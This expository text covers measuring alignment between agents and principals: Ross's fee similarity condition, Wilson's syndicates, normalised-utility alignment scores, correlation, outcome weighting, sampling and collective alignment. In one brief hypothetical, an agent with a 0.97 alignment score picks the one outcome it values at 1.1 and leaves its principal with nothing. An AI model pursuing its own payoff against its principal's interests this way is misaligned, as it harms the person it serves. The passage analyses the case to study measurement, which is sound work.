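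A small error in a recorded payoff can also make the test fail. Suppose somebody records P1's payoff at (A,A) as 23.1 instead of 23. P1 now appears to need a gamble with a 50.2% chance of (A,B), and (B,B) otherwise, to give up (A,A), while the car needs a 50% chance. They disagree only about gambles between those two probabilities, but P1 fails the test just as P2 does. Distinguishing the two failures requires a score for partial agreement.

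### What a failed test means

When the test fails, we can use the proof by the largest difference to find two profiles that the agent and the principal rank differently. If they disagree about which outcomes are best or worst, as P2 and the car do, two sure outcomes are enough. Otherwise, we take the outcome where their rescaled utilities differ most, which is (A,A) for the car and P3.

We then compare (A,A) with the profiles in which the second car takes route B and the first takes route A with probability $p$. The earlier example used 40%, but the car and P3 disagree about which is better for any $p$ strictly between 30% and 50%. Just below 50%, the car prefers (A,A), even though it gives P3 almost 2 points less on a scale of 10.

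An agent can fail the test and still make the choices its principal wants. The first car and P3 both prefer that it take route A whatever the other car does, so it always takes the route P3 wants. P2 would gain 6 or 1 from route B, depending on what the other car does, so the car always takes the wrong route for P2.

P3's disagreement would start to matter if the car could negotiate. Suppose the cars are about to settle on (A,A), and the second car offers to stay on route B if the first takes route A with probability 40%. The first car would refuse, and P3 would lose a point on average. The exact test is for an agent that might face any comparison, and a weaker test is enough for someone who only wants the car to pick the right route.

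### Fees that make an agent agree

P3 cannot change the car's payoffs, but an employer can change an agent's payoffs by choosing how to pay the agent. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, asked which payments make the agent want what the principal wants. Suppose an investor, the principal, hires a manager, the agent, to choose between risky projects. A project pays an uncertain amount $w$. The manager gets a fee $f(w)$ and the investor keeps the rest, $w-f(w)$. Each cares only about their own money, and they agree on the probabilities.

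If $U$ is the manager's utility function for money and $V$ is the investor's, the condition that Ross calls *similarity* is

$$V(w-f(w))=a\,U(f(w))+b$$

for every $w$, with $a$ positive. This is the exact test again, with amounts of money in place of outcomes. A manager whose fee satisfies it will choose the project that the investor most wants, without any instructions. Conversely, by the uniqueness theorem, no other kind of fee makes the two rank all risky projects alike.

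A fee that meets this condition may still be a bad deal for both the investor and the manager. Suppose the investor is risk-neutral, so that $V(x)=x$, while the manager's utility is $\sqrt{x}$. One fee that satisfies similarity pays the manager 1 when the project pays 3, and 9 when it pays 15. The investor keeps 2 and 6, which is twice the manager's utilities of 1 and 3.

If a project pays 3 or 15 with equal probability, the manager's expected utility is 2, the same as from a guaranteed fee of 4. The investor receives 4 on average, out of the project's average payoff of 9. Both would be better off with a fixed fee of 4.5, because the investor, who is indifferent to risk, would then bear all of it. But a fixed fee would make the manager indifferent between all projects, which is the constant case that the test treats separately.

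A fee is *Pareto-efficient* if no other fee would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Ross credits Karl Borch with the condition for this. To find it, maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, $V(w-f)+\lambda\,U(f)$, separately at each payoff $w$. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how good a bargain the manager has struck. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

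$$V'(w-f(w))=\lambda\,U'(f(w)).$$

So the ratio of the investor's marginal utility of money to the manager's must be the same at every payoff. If it weren't, both could gain by shifting a little money to the manager at one payoff and back to the investor at another.

Now suppose that the fee is also similar. Differentiating the similarity condition with respect to $w$ gives

$$V'(w-f)\,(1-f')=a\,U'(f)\,f'.$$

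We can replace $V'(w-f)$ with $\lambda\,U'(f)$, and then $U'(f)$ cancels from both sides because it is positive. What remains is $\lambda(1-f')=a\,f'$, or

$$f'(w)=\frac{\lambda}{a+\lambda}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $w$, so the manager gets a linear fee, which is a constant plus the same share of every extra dollar.

Ross adds that any two of similarity, efficiency and linearity imply the third. This holds only if the manager's share is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the fixed fee of 4.5 is linear with a share of 0 and is efficient, but it does not satisfy similarity.

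### Which utility functions allow it

Most pairs of people can't have a fee with all three properties. Ross found that they can, over a range of bargains, only if both have *linear risk tolerance* with the same slope. Risk tolerance is $-U'/U''$, which is large for somebody who needs little compensation for taking a risk. Each extra dollar must change it by a fixed amount, the same for both people. Two people with logarithmic utility meet this condition, as do two people whose risk tolerance doesn't change with wealth. Ross deferred the full proof to a chapter on the principle of similarity, which appeared in *Essays on Economic Behavior Under Uncertainty* (Balch, McFadden and Wu, 1974).

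Other pairs may agree at only one share. Suppose any sum is worth as much to the manager as nine times that sum is to the investor. A fee of one tenth of the payoff then aligns them perfectly, whatever the shape of the manager's utility function. If the manager negotiates a fee of one fifth instead, they generally no longer agree. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, prove that outside Ross's class, linear shares can be efficient only at isolated bargains like this one.

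The easiest case to work out has constant risk tolerance. Measure money in millions of dollars, and let the manager's utility be $U(x)=-e^{-2x}$ and the investor's $V(x)=-e^{-x}$. Their *absolute risk aversion*, the reciprocal of risk tolerance, is then 2 for the manager and 1 for the investor. The efficiency condition becomes

$$e^{-(w-f)}=2\lambda\,e^{-2f}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $-w+f=\ln(2\lambda)-2f$, and so

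$$f(w)=\frac{w}{3}+k,\qquad k=\frac{\ln(2\lambda)}{3}.$$

With this fee, $U(f(w))=-e^{-2w/3-2k}$ and $V(w-f(w))=-e^{-2w/3+k}$. The second is $e^{3k}$ times the first, so the fee passes the exact test with $a=e^{3k}$ and $b=0$. The same calculation with other numbers gives the general rule that each party's share of the risk is the other's risk aversion divided by the sum of their risk aversions, which *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) describes as well known. Here the manager's share is $1/(2+1)=1/3$.

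Suppose a project gains $3 million or loses $750,000 with equal probability, and $k$ is 0. With a one-third share, the manager gains $1 million or loses $250,000, and the investor gains $2 million or loses $500,000. The manager is twice as averse to risk but bears half as much of it, so both have an expected utility of about −0.89. Doing nothing has a utility of −1, so both want the project. If they split everything equally, the expected utility is about −1.08 for the manager and −0.84 for the investor. The manager would then turn down a project that the investor wants, so an equal split does not give them the same interests.

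The constant $k$ is a fixed payment that determines how the principal and agent split the gain from working together. With these utility functions, it does not affect how either of them ranks projects.

Ross calls the class of utility functions with linear risk tolerance important but very limited, so he also asks which tasks cause no trouble whatever the two utility functions are. One is a choice in which some act pays at least as much as any other in every circumstance. Any agent whose fee rises with the payoff will choose that act. Another such task is estimation, where the agent guesses an unknown quantity and the payoff depends on the size of the error. Ross shows that for these tasks, the fee that is best for the principal is also Pareto-efficient.

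### Groups that decide as one person

Ross took the similarity condition from Robert Wilson's *The theory of syndicates* (1968). Wilson defined a *syndicate* as a group of people who must make a common decision under uncertainty and share the resulting payoff. He wanted to know when one utility function could represent the whole group, partly because syndicates often leave their decisions to professional managers.

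A group utility function always exists if the members agree on the probabilities and on how much weight to give each member's utility. For each possible payoff, they choose the division with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and they rank projects by the expected value of that sum. But the ranking generally depends on the weights, so the members can't choose a project until they agree on how to divide its payoff. A manager who chooses projects based on their own share may not follow the group's ranking.

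Linear risk tolerance with a common slope removes both problems. Pratt and Zeckhauser credit Wilson with noting that the members of such a group share every risk in fixed proportions after side payments, and that their choice between projects doesn't depend on the side payments. The group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members'. For the investor and the manager it is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so together they act like one person with risk aversion 2/3. Under the one-third fee, each of them separately also has risk aversion 2/3 toward the total payoff, as the term $-2w/3$ in both exponents shows.

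All other groups behave strangely. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider groups that need everybody's consent, and prove that in almost every starting position there are two projects that such a group would reject however it divided them, although it would accept a coin toss between them. They call this a "Horror". Different projects suit different members, so each project alone leaves somebody worse off, but the toss gives every member a chance of the project that suits her. No single person who satisfies the independence axiom could behave like this, because if she considers two options worse than nothing, she also considers a mixture of them worse than nothing. Pratt and Zeckhauser still think the group's behaviour may be less unreasonable than it looks.

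All this assumes that people agree on the probabilities. If they don't, they can disagree about a project even when the similarity condition holds. Under the one-third fee, the investor and the manager both want the project that gains $3 million or loses $750,000 if its chance of success is above about 43%. If the manager puts that chance at 50% and the investor puts it at 40%, the manager will accept the project but the investor would refuse it.

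Wilson claimed that a group whose members have different beliefs acts like one person exactly when the members' shares are linear in the payoff in each state of the world. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. The counterexample in their 1981 draft, *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, has three members. Two have logarithmic utilities and different beliefs, and together they act like one person whose beliefs match those of the third member, who has a square-root utility.

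With the weights in the example, the third member's share is the square of what the pair receives. When the total is 6, the pair gets 2 and the third member gets 4. When it is 12, they get 3 and 9. The shares are far from linear, yet the three act as one. This depends on a coincidence of beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that a group must share linearly if it is to act as one whatever its members believe.

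### The cost of effort

Ross's manager cares only about the fee, and so doesn't mind whether a project is demanding or easy. Harris and Raviv (1979) point out that in the work of Wilson and Ross, interests diverge only because attitudes to risk differ. They add that in most agency relationships the agent would also prefer to work less, while the principal doesn't care how hard the agent works as long as the payoff is the same.

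If the manager dislikes effort, no fee that depends only on the payoff can pass the exact test. When two projects have the same chances of every payoff but one needs more work, the investor is indifferent between them. The manager expects the same fee from both and so strictly prefers the easier one.

Suppose some extra work would raise the payoff by $600,000 for certain, and the manager would need at least $300,000 to do it. Under the one-third fee, the manager would get only $200,000 of the increase and so wouldn't do the work, although the two of them together would gain $300,000 from it. A share of more than half would solve this, but it would also make the manager turn down the project that gains $3 million or loses $750,000, as the equal split did.

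The investor could avoid all this by paying for the work itself. As Ross notes, a fee that depended directly on the agent's act could force the act the principal wants. But Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency*, assumes the principal can't observe the act and has to base the fee on what is observable. Such a fee both allocates risk and creates incentives, as Shavell (1979) describes in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, these two functions conflict when the agent is risk-averse, because strong incentives to work often expose the agent to unwanted risk.

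How much this matters depends on the job. Peter Diamond distinguishes managers' efforts from their choices, and thinks the choices often matter much more than any variation in the cost of getting managers to work. In his model with three possible states of the world, the best fee approaches a linear function of the payoff as the cost of effort becomes small compared with the sums at stake. A fund manager who does much the same work whichever investment she picks is close to that case. A door-to-door salesman is far from it, because his results depend mainly on how many doors he knocks on.

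## Measuring partial agreement

P2 and P3 both fail the exact test against the first car, but P3 shares far more of the car's preferences. Adding up the gaps between the two payoffs at each outcome is a poor way to measure this difference, because the total depends on the arbitrary zero and unit of each scale. The total is 85 for the car and P1, 14 for the car and P2, and 4 for the car and P3, so P1 would count as by far the worst match even though it agrees with the car about everything.

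Some researchers compare ranks instead, because ranks have no units. *ARCANE* (2025), a framework for AI systems in which a manager directs several workers, calls the workers' stand-in utility function "functionally aligned" if it ranks outputs in the same order as the stakeholder's own utility function. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) measures harmony between two debaters by the rank correlation of their payoffs. Both methods would count P3 as agreeing fully with the car, because they ignore the gambles that the two disagree about.

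### Putting payoffs on a common scale

Sourbut and colleagues keep the payoffs but remove the arbitrary zero and unit first. From every payoff they subtract a *shift* $c(u)$, a single number calculated from the whole list of payoffs. They then divide by a *norm* $m$, which measures the size of the list that remains:

$$u_\nu=\frac{u-c(u)}{m(u-c(u))}.$$

The result $u_\nu$ is the normalised utility function. If $u$ is constant, the shift leaves only zeros, and $u_\nu$ is defined as zero to avoid dividing by zero.

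The shift must satisfy $c(a\,u+b)=a\,c(u)+b$, so that it scales and translates with the payoffs. The mean payoff does this, and so does the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs. A norm assigns a size to each list of numbers and has three properties: only a list of zeros has size zero, multiplying a list by $k$ multiplies its size by $|k|$, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes (the *triangle inequality*). The most familiar norm is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squares.

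If $u$ is the agent's utility function and $v$ the principal's, their *individual alignment* is

$$1-\tfrac12\,m(v_\nu-u_\nu).$$

Sourbut and colleagues use the mean and the Euclidean norm in their experiments. The car's payoffs have a mean of 2.75, and subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. Their squares sum to 18.75, so the norm is about 4.33. The same steps for the passengers give the following normalised payoffs.

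| | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) | Alignment with the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.64 | |
| P1 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.64 | 1 |
| P2 | −0.64 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| P3 | −0.10 | 0.83 | −0.23 | −0.50 | 0.88 |

P1's payoffs now match the car's exactly. P3's original payoffs differed from the car's only at (A,B), but its normalised payoffs differ at all four outcomes, because the 10 at (A,B) increases both the mean and the scale of P3's payoffs.

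### What scores of 1 and 0 mean

The first lemma that Sourbut and colleagues prove is that two utility functions have equal normalised versions exactly when they express the same preferences. Suppose first that $u$ and $v$ express the same preferences. By the uniqueness theorem, $v=a\,u+b$ with $a$ positive. The rule for the shift gives

$$v-c(v)=a\,u+b-a\,c(u)-b=a\,(u-c(u)).$$

The norm of the right side is $a$ times the norm of $u-c(u)$, so $a$ cancels when we divide, and $v_\nu=u_\nu$.

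For the converse, suppose that $u_\nu=v_\nu$ and that neither is zero. We can undo the normalisation by multiplying by the norm and adding the shift back. Writing $m_u$ and $m_v$ for the two norms, we get

$$v=\frac{m_v}{m_u}\,u+\Big(c(v)-\frac{m_v}{m_u}\,c(u)\Big),$$

which is a positive affine transformation of $u$. If both normalised functions are zero, both players are indifferent between everything, so they have the same preferences in that case too. (The published proof divides by the norms without setting this case aside.)

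A score of 1 therefore means identical preferences. The score is 1 exactly when $m(v_\nu-u_\nu)=0$, which requires $v_\nu=u_\nu$.

Every normalised utility function has size 1 unless it is constant, so by the triangle inequality the distance between two of them is at most 2. The score therefore never falls below 0. If the principal's preferences are the reverse of the agent's, then $v=-a\,u+b$ with $a$ positive, and the same algebra as before gives $v_\nu=-u_\nu$. The distance is $m(2u_\nu)=2$, so the score is 0.

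That step applies the rule for the shift to a negative multiplier, where some common shifts break it. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) subtracts the lowest payoff, as the proof by the largest difference does. That works for recognising identical preferences, but when the signs of all the payoffs change, the lowest payoff becomes the highest. With this shift and the Euclidean norm, the car would have a score of 0.41 with a passenger whose preferences were exactly opposite.

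Conversely, does a score of 0 guarantee opposite preferences? It does if the norm is *strictly convex*, which means that the midpoint between two different lists of size 1 always has a size below 1. Suppose that $u_\nu$ and $v_\nu$ are at distance 2. Then the midpoint between $u_\nu$ and $-v_\nu$ has size $\tfrac12 m(u_\nu-v_\nu)=1$. Under a strictly convex norm, this is possible only if $u_\nu$ and $-v_\nu$ are the same list. So $v_\nu=-u_\nu$, and the preferences are opposite. (Sourbut and colleagues state strict convexity for any two different lists, which no norm satisfies, because the inequality becomes an equality when one list is twice the other. The proof needs it only for lists of size 1.)

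Indifferent players are an exception to the claim about opposite preferences. If agent and principal are both indifferent between everything, each prefers $L$ to $M$ exactly when the other prefers $M$ to $L$, because neither player ever has a preference. Their preferences are therefore both identical and opposite, and the score is 1. If only one of them is indifferent, the distance equals the size of the other's normalised utility function, which is 1, so the score is ½ whatever the other wants.

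This makes the score jump when an agent becomes indifferent. An agent with P2's payoffs divided by a million is almost indifferent, but its score with the car is still 0.18, because normalising restores the payoffs to full size. If its payoffs shrink to zero, the score jumps to ½. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) explains that no choice of distance can avoid such jumps. Payoffs arbitrarily close to constant can represent any preferences, so every set of preferences is arbitrarily close to indifference. The paper therefore leaves the indifferent player out of its space.

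### Norms that exaggerate conflict

The sum of absolute values is a norm, but it is not strictly convex. For example, the lists (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) both have mean 0 and size 1, so they are already normalised. Their difference is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which has size 2, so the score is 0.

If these are payoffs in the two-car game, the first player cares about the second car's route only when the first car is on route A, and the second player cares about it only when the first car is on route B. Each wants the second car on A in the case they care about. If a coin toss decides the first car's route, both therefore prefer that the second car take A. They are far from being opponents, but the score puts them as far apart as two players can be. With the Euclidean norm, their score is about 0.29.

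The largest absolute value, or *max norm*, has the same defect. Sourbut and colleagues compare two players with payoffs (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The first player likes the third outcome best and the first outcome least. The second player likes the third outcome least and is indifferent between the other two. The distance between them is the maximum possible because their payoffs for the third outcome are 1 and −1. Yet the second player isn't the first one's opposite, which would be (1, 0, −1).

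We should also use the same norm for normalising and for measuring distance. If we normalise with the max norm and measure with the Euclidean one, (−1, 0, 1) is at distance 2.83 from its opposite, (1, 0, −1), but 3 from (1, 1, −1), so a partial opponent gets a lower agreement score than a complete one.

Sourbut and colleagues nevertheless use the max norm in a worked example because it gives cleaner numbers, though they acknowledge that it does not meet all their requirements. (They print the shift in that example as half the range of the payoffs, but they subtract the midpoint of the range, which is correct.) The passenger they originally gave the first car has payoffs 2, 3, 4 and 3, and scores 1/3 in their example and about 0.24 with the mean and the Euclidean norm. P2 scores 1/3 and 0.18. So the two passengers are equally well served under the max norm, but one is better served than the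 other under the Euclidean norm.

### Alignment as correlation

With the mean and the Euclidean norm, the score depends only on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. To see this, expand the square of the distance:

$$\lVert v_\nu-u_\nu\rVert^2=\lVert v_\nu\rVert^2+\lVert u_\nu\rVert^2-2\sum_s u_\nu(s)\,v_\nu(s)=2-2\rho.$$

The first two terms are 1 each. The sum in the last term multiplies the two players' deviations from their means and divides by the sizes of those deviations, which is the definition of the Pearson correlation $\rho$. Taking the square root and halving it gives

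$$\text{alignment}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

For the car and P2, the products of the deviations add up to −6.25, and the squared deviations add up to 18.75 for each, so $\rho=-1/3$ and the score is $1-\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.18. For P3, $\rho$ is about 0.973 and the score is about 0.88.

The square root makes the score fall quickly as the correlation drops below 1. A correlation of 0.99 gives a score of 0.93, and 0.9 gives only 0.78. An agent whose payoffs are uncorrelated with the principal's scores 0.29, which is lower than the ½ scored by an agent with no preferences. An agent with preferences needs a correlation of 0.5 to reach ½.

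A result by Durand and colleagues supports comparing preferences by correlation. They imagine that Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences. If Alice takes the shortest path from her own preferences to Betty's, they think she should keep every preference that the two shared at the start. They also require that relabelling the options leave all distances unchanged. They prove that with at least four options, the only smooth way of measuring distance that meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit, is by the angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $\rho$. Alignment equals $1-\sin(\theta/2)$, so alignment and the angle rank pairs of players from most to least similar in the same order. The angle is about 13 degrees between the car and P3, and about 109 degrees between the car and P2.

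The relabelling condition is natural in a vote, the application Durand and colleagues have in mind, because a voting rule should not favour one candidate over another in advance. It is much less natural in a game, where some outcomes may be far more likely or important than others. Without this condition, many other distances preserve Alice's and Betty's agreements along the shortest path, including every version of the angle that gives some outcomes more weight than others.

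### How much each outcome counts

If some outcomes should count more than others, each outcome $s$ gets a weight $d(s)$, and the weights add up to one. The shift becomes the weighted mean, and the norm becomes the square root of the weighted sum of squares. The formula for alignment stays the same, except that a weighted correlation replaces $\rho$.

P1's score is 1 whatever the weights, but P2's can change a great deal. Suppose we weight the outcomes by how often they happen when the first car takes route A 99% of the time and the second car tosses a coin. Then (A,A) and (A,B) each get 49.5%, and the other two get 0.5% each. P2's score rises from 0.18 to 0.72, although nobody's payoffs or preferences have changed. It rises because 99% of the weight is now on outcomes where the first car takes route A, and in that case P2 and the first car both want the second car on route B. They disagree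 about the first car's route, but this has little effect on the score because the first car rarely takes route B.

If the last 1% of the weight disappeared too, P2 would have a score of 1. Sourbut and colleagues therefore give every outcome some weight. They reject weighting only the outcomes that the players would reach in equilibrium, even though disagreement about the rest might seem harmless, because those outcomes depend on how capable the players are. They want to measure alignment separately from capability.

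The weights can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a principal has utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 for three outcomes. The principal must choose between one agent with utilities 0, 0.2 and 1 and another with 0, 0.85 and 1. With equal weights, the first agent scores 0.83 and the second 0.81. If the worst and middle outcomes each have a weight of 45% and the best has 10%, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.82. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which agent is closer to the principal, since it only distinguishes identical preferences from different ones.

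Equal weights are also a choice, and the score they produce depends on how we describe the game. If route A has two identical lanes and we list them as separate strategies for the first car, (A,A) and (A,B) each appear twice. P2's score then rises from 0.18 to 0.20, only because the table has more rows.

In real payoff tables, measured agreement can depend heavily on how the outcomes are weighted. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes AI safety scenarios as games between two players. Across its games, the two players' payoffs have a correlation of 0.99 at outcomes where both make the same choice and −0.71 at outcomes where they make different choices. The players would therefore appear to agree almost perfectly if a score gave most of the weight to the matching outcomes, and to be in serious conflict if it gave most of the weight to the others.

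Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, asks researchers who measure alignment by correlation to declare which situations they sample. Agents that an experimenter sets up as opponents may not have negatively correlated objectives in the situations they can actually reach. Farzulla also tried to use a single index to predict how badly groups of learning agents coordinate. The index combined this correlation with the agents' stakes and a measure of missing information, and it did worse than a model that treated these components separately. This is one exploratory working paper, but it gives some reason to test an alignment score by itself before combining it with other measures.

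### Estimating alignment from a sample

A game with thirteen players and two strategies each has 8,192 outcomes, and possibly no one knows the payoffs for all of them. Sourbut and colleagues therefore tested whether a sample of outcomes is enough to estimate alignment and the agents' capabilities. They generated 100 random delegation games of various sizes, from 10 to 10,000 outcomes, and sampled outcomes at random from each, along with the agents' and principals' payoffs. They calculated their measures as if the sampled outcomes were the whole game and compared the results with the true values.

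Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability because it requires only the two payoffs at each sampled outcome. To measure capability, we have to know how much better or worse an agent could have done, which we may never learn from its actual play.

The usual formula for the error of a correlation is a rough guide to the sample size needed. For roughly bell-shaped payoffs, the typical error is about $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\rho$ is the true correlation and $n$ is the number of sampled outcomes. With 100 samples and a true correlation of 0, the error is about 0.1, which changes the score by about 0.04 in either direction. A game with 10,000 outcomes needs hardly any more samples than a game with 1,000.

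Random games are a favourable case, because any disagreement is spread over all the outcomes. The payoffs of the car and P3, however, differ only at (A,B), so a sample that misses (A,B) gives them a score of 1. With only two sampled outcomes, the estimate is always 1 or 0, unless a player is indifferent between them. The sample must also come from the distribution that supplies the weights. If we collect outcomes by watching the first car drive, and it takes route A 99% of the time, our estimate for P2 will be near 0.72 instead of 0.18.

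### Counting disagreements

Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, call distances between normalised utility functions "rather ad-hoc", because there is no rule for choosing the normalisation. They propose using the probability that two people rank a randomly drawn pair of lotteries differently. This *probabilistic distance* uses only the preferences, so it doesn't depend on which utility functions represent them. It is zero exactly when one utility function is a positive affine transformation of the other.

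*Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) shows how to estimate the probability that two people rank a random pair of lotteries differently. For four outcomes, we draw three random numbers between 0 and 1. These cut the interval into four pieces, whose lengths are the probabilities of a random lottery. We generate a second lottery the same way and check whether the two people rank the pair differently. After repeating this for many pairs, we take the fraction ranked differently as the estimate.

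This measure is closely related to correlation. If the difference between the two lotteries is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of disagreement is the angle $\theta$ divided by 180 degrees. That gives about 7% for the car and P3, and about 61% for the car and P2. Lotteries drawn by the method above don't have exactly this property, so their percentages differ somewhat.

Counting disagreements also requires a choice of weights. Drawing lotteries uniformly is one choice among many, and Ha and Haddawy recommend drawing only from the options people actually face, when those are known. Ha and colleagues call the choice of which options to include a subtle issue. Every disagreement also counts the same, however much or little the people care about the difference between the two lotteries.

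The measure still works when we know only some of people's preferences. In one study, 44 students each answered 42 questions of the form "how many years of life for certain are as good to you as an even chance of $m$ years or $n$ years?" The answers narrow down a student's utility function but don't determine it, so we can't calculate a correlation without first filling the gaps. Ha and colleagues instead average the probabilistic distance over all utility functions that fit the answers. They also report that a film recommendation system made more accurate recommendations with this distance than with Pearson's correlation, though that system compared preferences over films rather than lotteries.

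### Utility for money

Recent work on learning people's utility for money mostly measures the distance between utility functions directly. *IncVNM* (2026), a recommender system that learns a user's utility function step by step, fixes the utility at the lowest and highest sums of money and uses the area between the two graphs. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses this area and the largest vertical gap. For the utility functions $x$ and $\sqrt{x}$ between 0 and 1, the area is 1/6, and the largest gap is 1/4, at $x=1/4$.

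These two distances correspond to the sum of absolute values and the max norm, so neither is strictly convex. Strict convexity isn't needed here to recognise people with opposite preferences, because nobody in these models prefers less money to more. But the area still involves a choice of weights, since it counts every dollar of the range equally. If most real decisions are about small sums, disagreements about small sums should count for more.

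### Small disagreements with large consequences

An average over outcomes can hide an important disagreement. Suppose a game has 1,000 outcomes, and the principal gets 1 at half of them and 0 at the other half. The agent's payoffs are the same, except that the agent gets 1.1 at one of the outcomes where the principal gets 0. The correlation is about 0.998 and the alignment score is 0.97. But if the agent can choose freely among the outcomes, it will choose the one that gives it 1.1, and the principal will get 0.

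The max norm, with the midpoint as the shift, would detect this because it depends only on the largest difference. But it gives this pair a score of 0, as if the two functions disagreed about everything. A principal worried about a powerful agent might still prefer that score to 0.97.

Another approach is to measure what the principal loses. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies principals who each report their preferences to a proxy that then plays for them. A principal's *regret* is the best available payoff minus the payoff the proxy gets her. The paper also defines a *within-range regret*, which compares the proxy's choice only with actions it would take after some other report, and so equals what the principal could gain by lying to the proxy. In 60,000 random games, the within-range regret was smaller than the full regret 58% of the time, and it averaged 1.17, compared with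 1.64 for the full regret. So a proxy can leave a principal with less than the best available payoff even when she can't gain by lying to it.

Regret is measured in the principal's own units of utility, so we can use it to compare how well two agents serve the same principal, but not how well one agent serves two principals. It also depends on the decision the agent faces. The first car causes P3 no regret when it chooses its own route, but causes some when it refuses the second car's offer to stay on route B.

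*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when a principal should leave a decision to an agent whose beliefs and utilities she doesn't know for certain. An agent that knows more than the principal may choose better for her even if it wants something slightly different. But the paper also proves that if a principal values an agent in the paper's technical sense, she must come to agree with its preferences over acts once she learns which beliefs and utilities drive its choices. Partial agreement, such as a score of 0.97, is therefore not enough for valuing an agent in this sense.

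*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) examines instead whether the principal's gains come from cases in which the agent does badly. In the pricing problems it studies, the 10% of cases worst for the agent contribute at most 20% of the principal's expected utility under the best solution. This percentage is meaningful for revenue, where zero means no money, but not for utilities in general, because adding a large constant to the principal's payoffs would push the share towards 10% in every problem.

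### Several imperfect agents for one person

A group of agents may serve a principal well even if no single agent's preferences closely match hers. Suppose the four outcomes of a journey are fast and scenic, fast and dull, slow and scenic, and slow and dull. One agent cares only about speed and has payoffs 1, 1, 0 and 0. Another cares only about scenery and has payoffs 1, 0, 1 and 0. The principal cares equally about both and has payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 0. Each agent has a correlation of 0.71 with her and a score of 0.62, but the two agents' payoffs add up exactly to hers.

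*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) defines alignment error as the gap between the person's utility function and the closest weighted combination of the agents' utility functions, with no negative weights. In one of its experiments, up to 100 imperfect agents rate films, and the target is the average human rating.

A theorem by Durand and colleagues explains why negative weights have to be excluded. A utility function is a combination of this kind, apart from an added constant, exactly when it respects every preference that all the agents share. So if the agents for speed and scenery both consider one lottery at least as good as another, their principal does too. When the two agents disagree, working out the principal's preference still requires knowing the right weights.

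## Several principals with one agent each

When several principals each have an agent, the principals can end up with a poor result as a group even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly. Suppose two agents have to agree on one of two plans, X or Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Principal 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1's utility is its principal's divided by 100, and agent 2's equals its principal's. Both pairs pass the exact test and have an individual alignment of 1. If the agents maximise their total utility, they choose Y, which gives them 1, over X, which gives them 0.1. But the principals' total is 10 under X and 1 under Y.

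Dividing agent 1's utility function by 100 doesn't change agent 1's preferences, because preferences don't determine the unit of a utility function. But agent 1 then counts for a hundredth as much in the total, so the agents choose as if they were adding 1% of principal 1's utility to all of principal 2's.

The principals' total has the same weakness. Changing principal 1's utilities to 0.1 and 0 would leave her preferences the same, but the principals' total would then favour Y too. So saying that X is better for the principals as a group assumes that their utilities are measured in the same unit.

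### What perfect agreement guarantees

Sourbut and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee in their Proposition 3. If each agent has its principal's preferences and the agents reach the highest total of their own utilities, the result is Pareto-efficient for the principals. Suppose some other profile made one principal better off and none worse off. Because the agents share their principals' preferences, that profile would also make one agent better off and none worse off, so the agents' total could not have been the highest.

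In the example, X and Y are both Pareto-efficient, so this guarantee doesn't help to choose between them. The second part of the proposition adds a condition on scale. Let $r^i$ be the norm of principal $i$'s utility function divided by the norm of agent $i$'s. If this ratio is the same number $r$ for every pair, then the principals' total is $r$ times the agents' total plus a constant, and both totals are highest at the same profiles. The ratios in the example are 100 and 1. Equal ratios aren't necessary in this example, since the agents would also pick X if agent 1's utilities were its principal's divided by 5. But only equal ratios guarantee the highest total for the principals whatever the outcomes are.

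### Collective alignment

Even with matching scales, the agents may want things they can't all have. In the two-car game, each car does best with the Autobahn to itself, which is worth 6. Sourbut and colleagues call the average of the players' best payoffs the *ideal welfare*, which is 6 here. The *maximal welfare*, the highest average the cars can reach, is only 4, when one car takes each route.

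Their measure of *collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the total. In the notation used for individual alignment, with $c^i$ for agent $i$'s shift and $m^i$ for the norm of its shifted utility function, the imaginary agent's utility function is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i (u^i-c^i)}{\sum_i m^i},$$

and the collective alignment is

$$\mathrm{CA}=1-\sum_i\frac{m^i}{\sum_j m^j}\;m(\mu-u^i_\nu).$$

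The last factor is the distance between agent $i$'s normalised utility function and $\mu$. Agents with larger scales get more weight, because their disagreements affect the total more.

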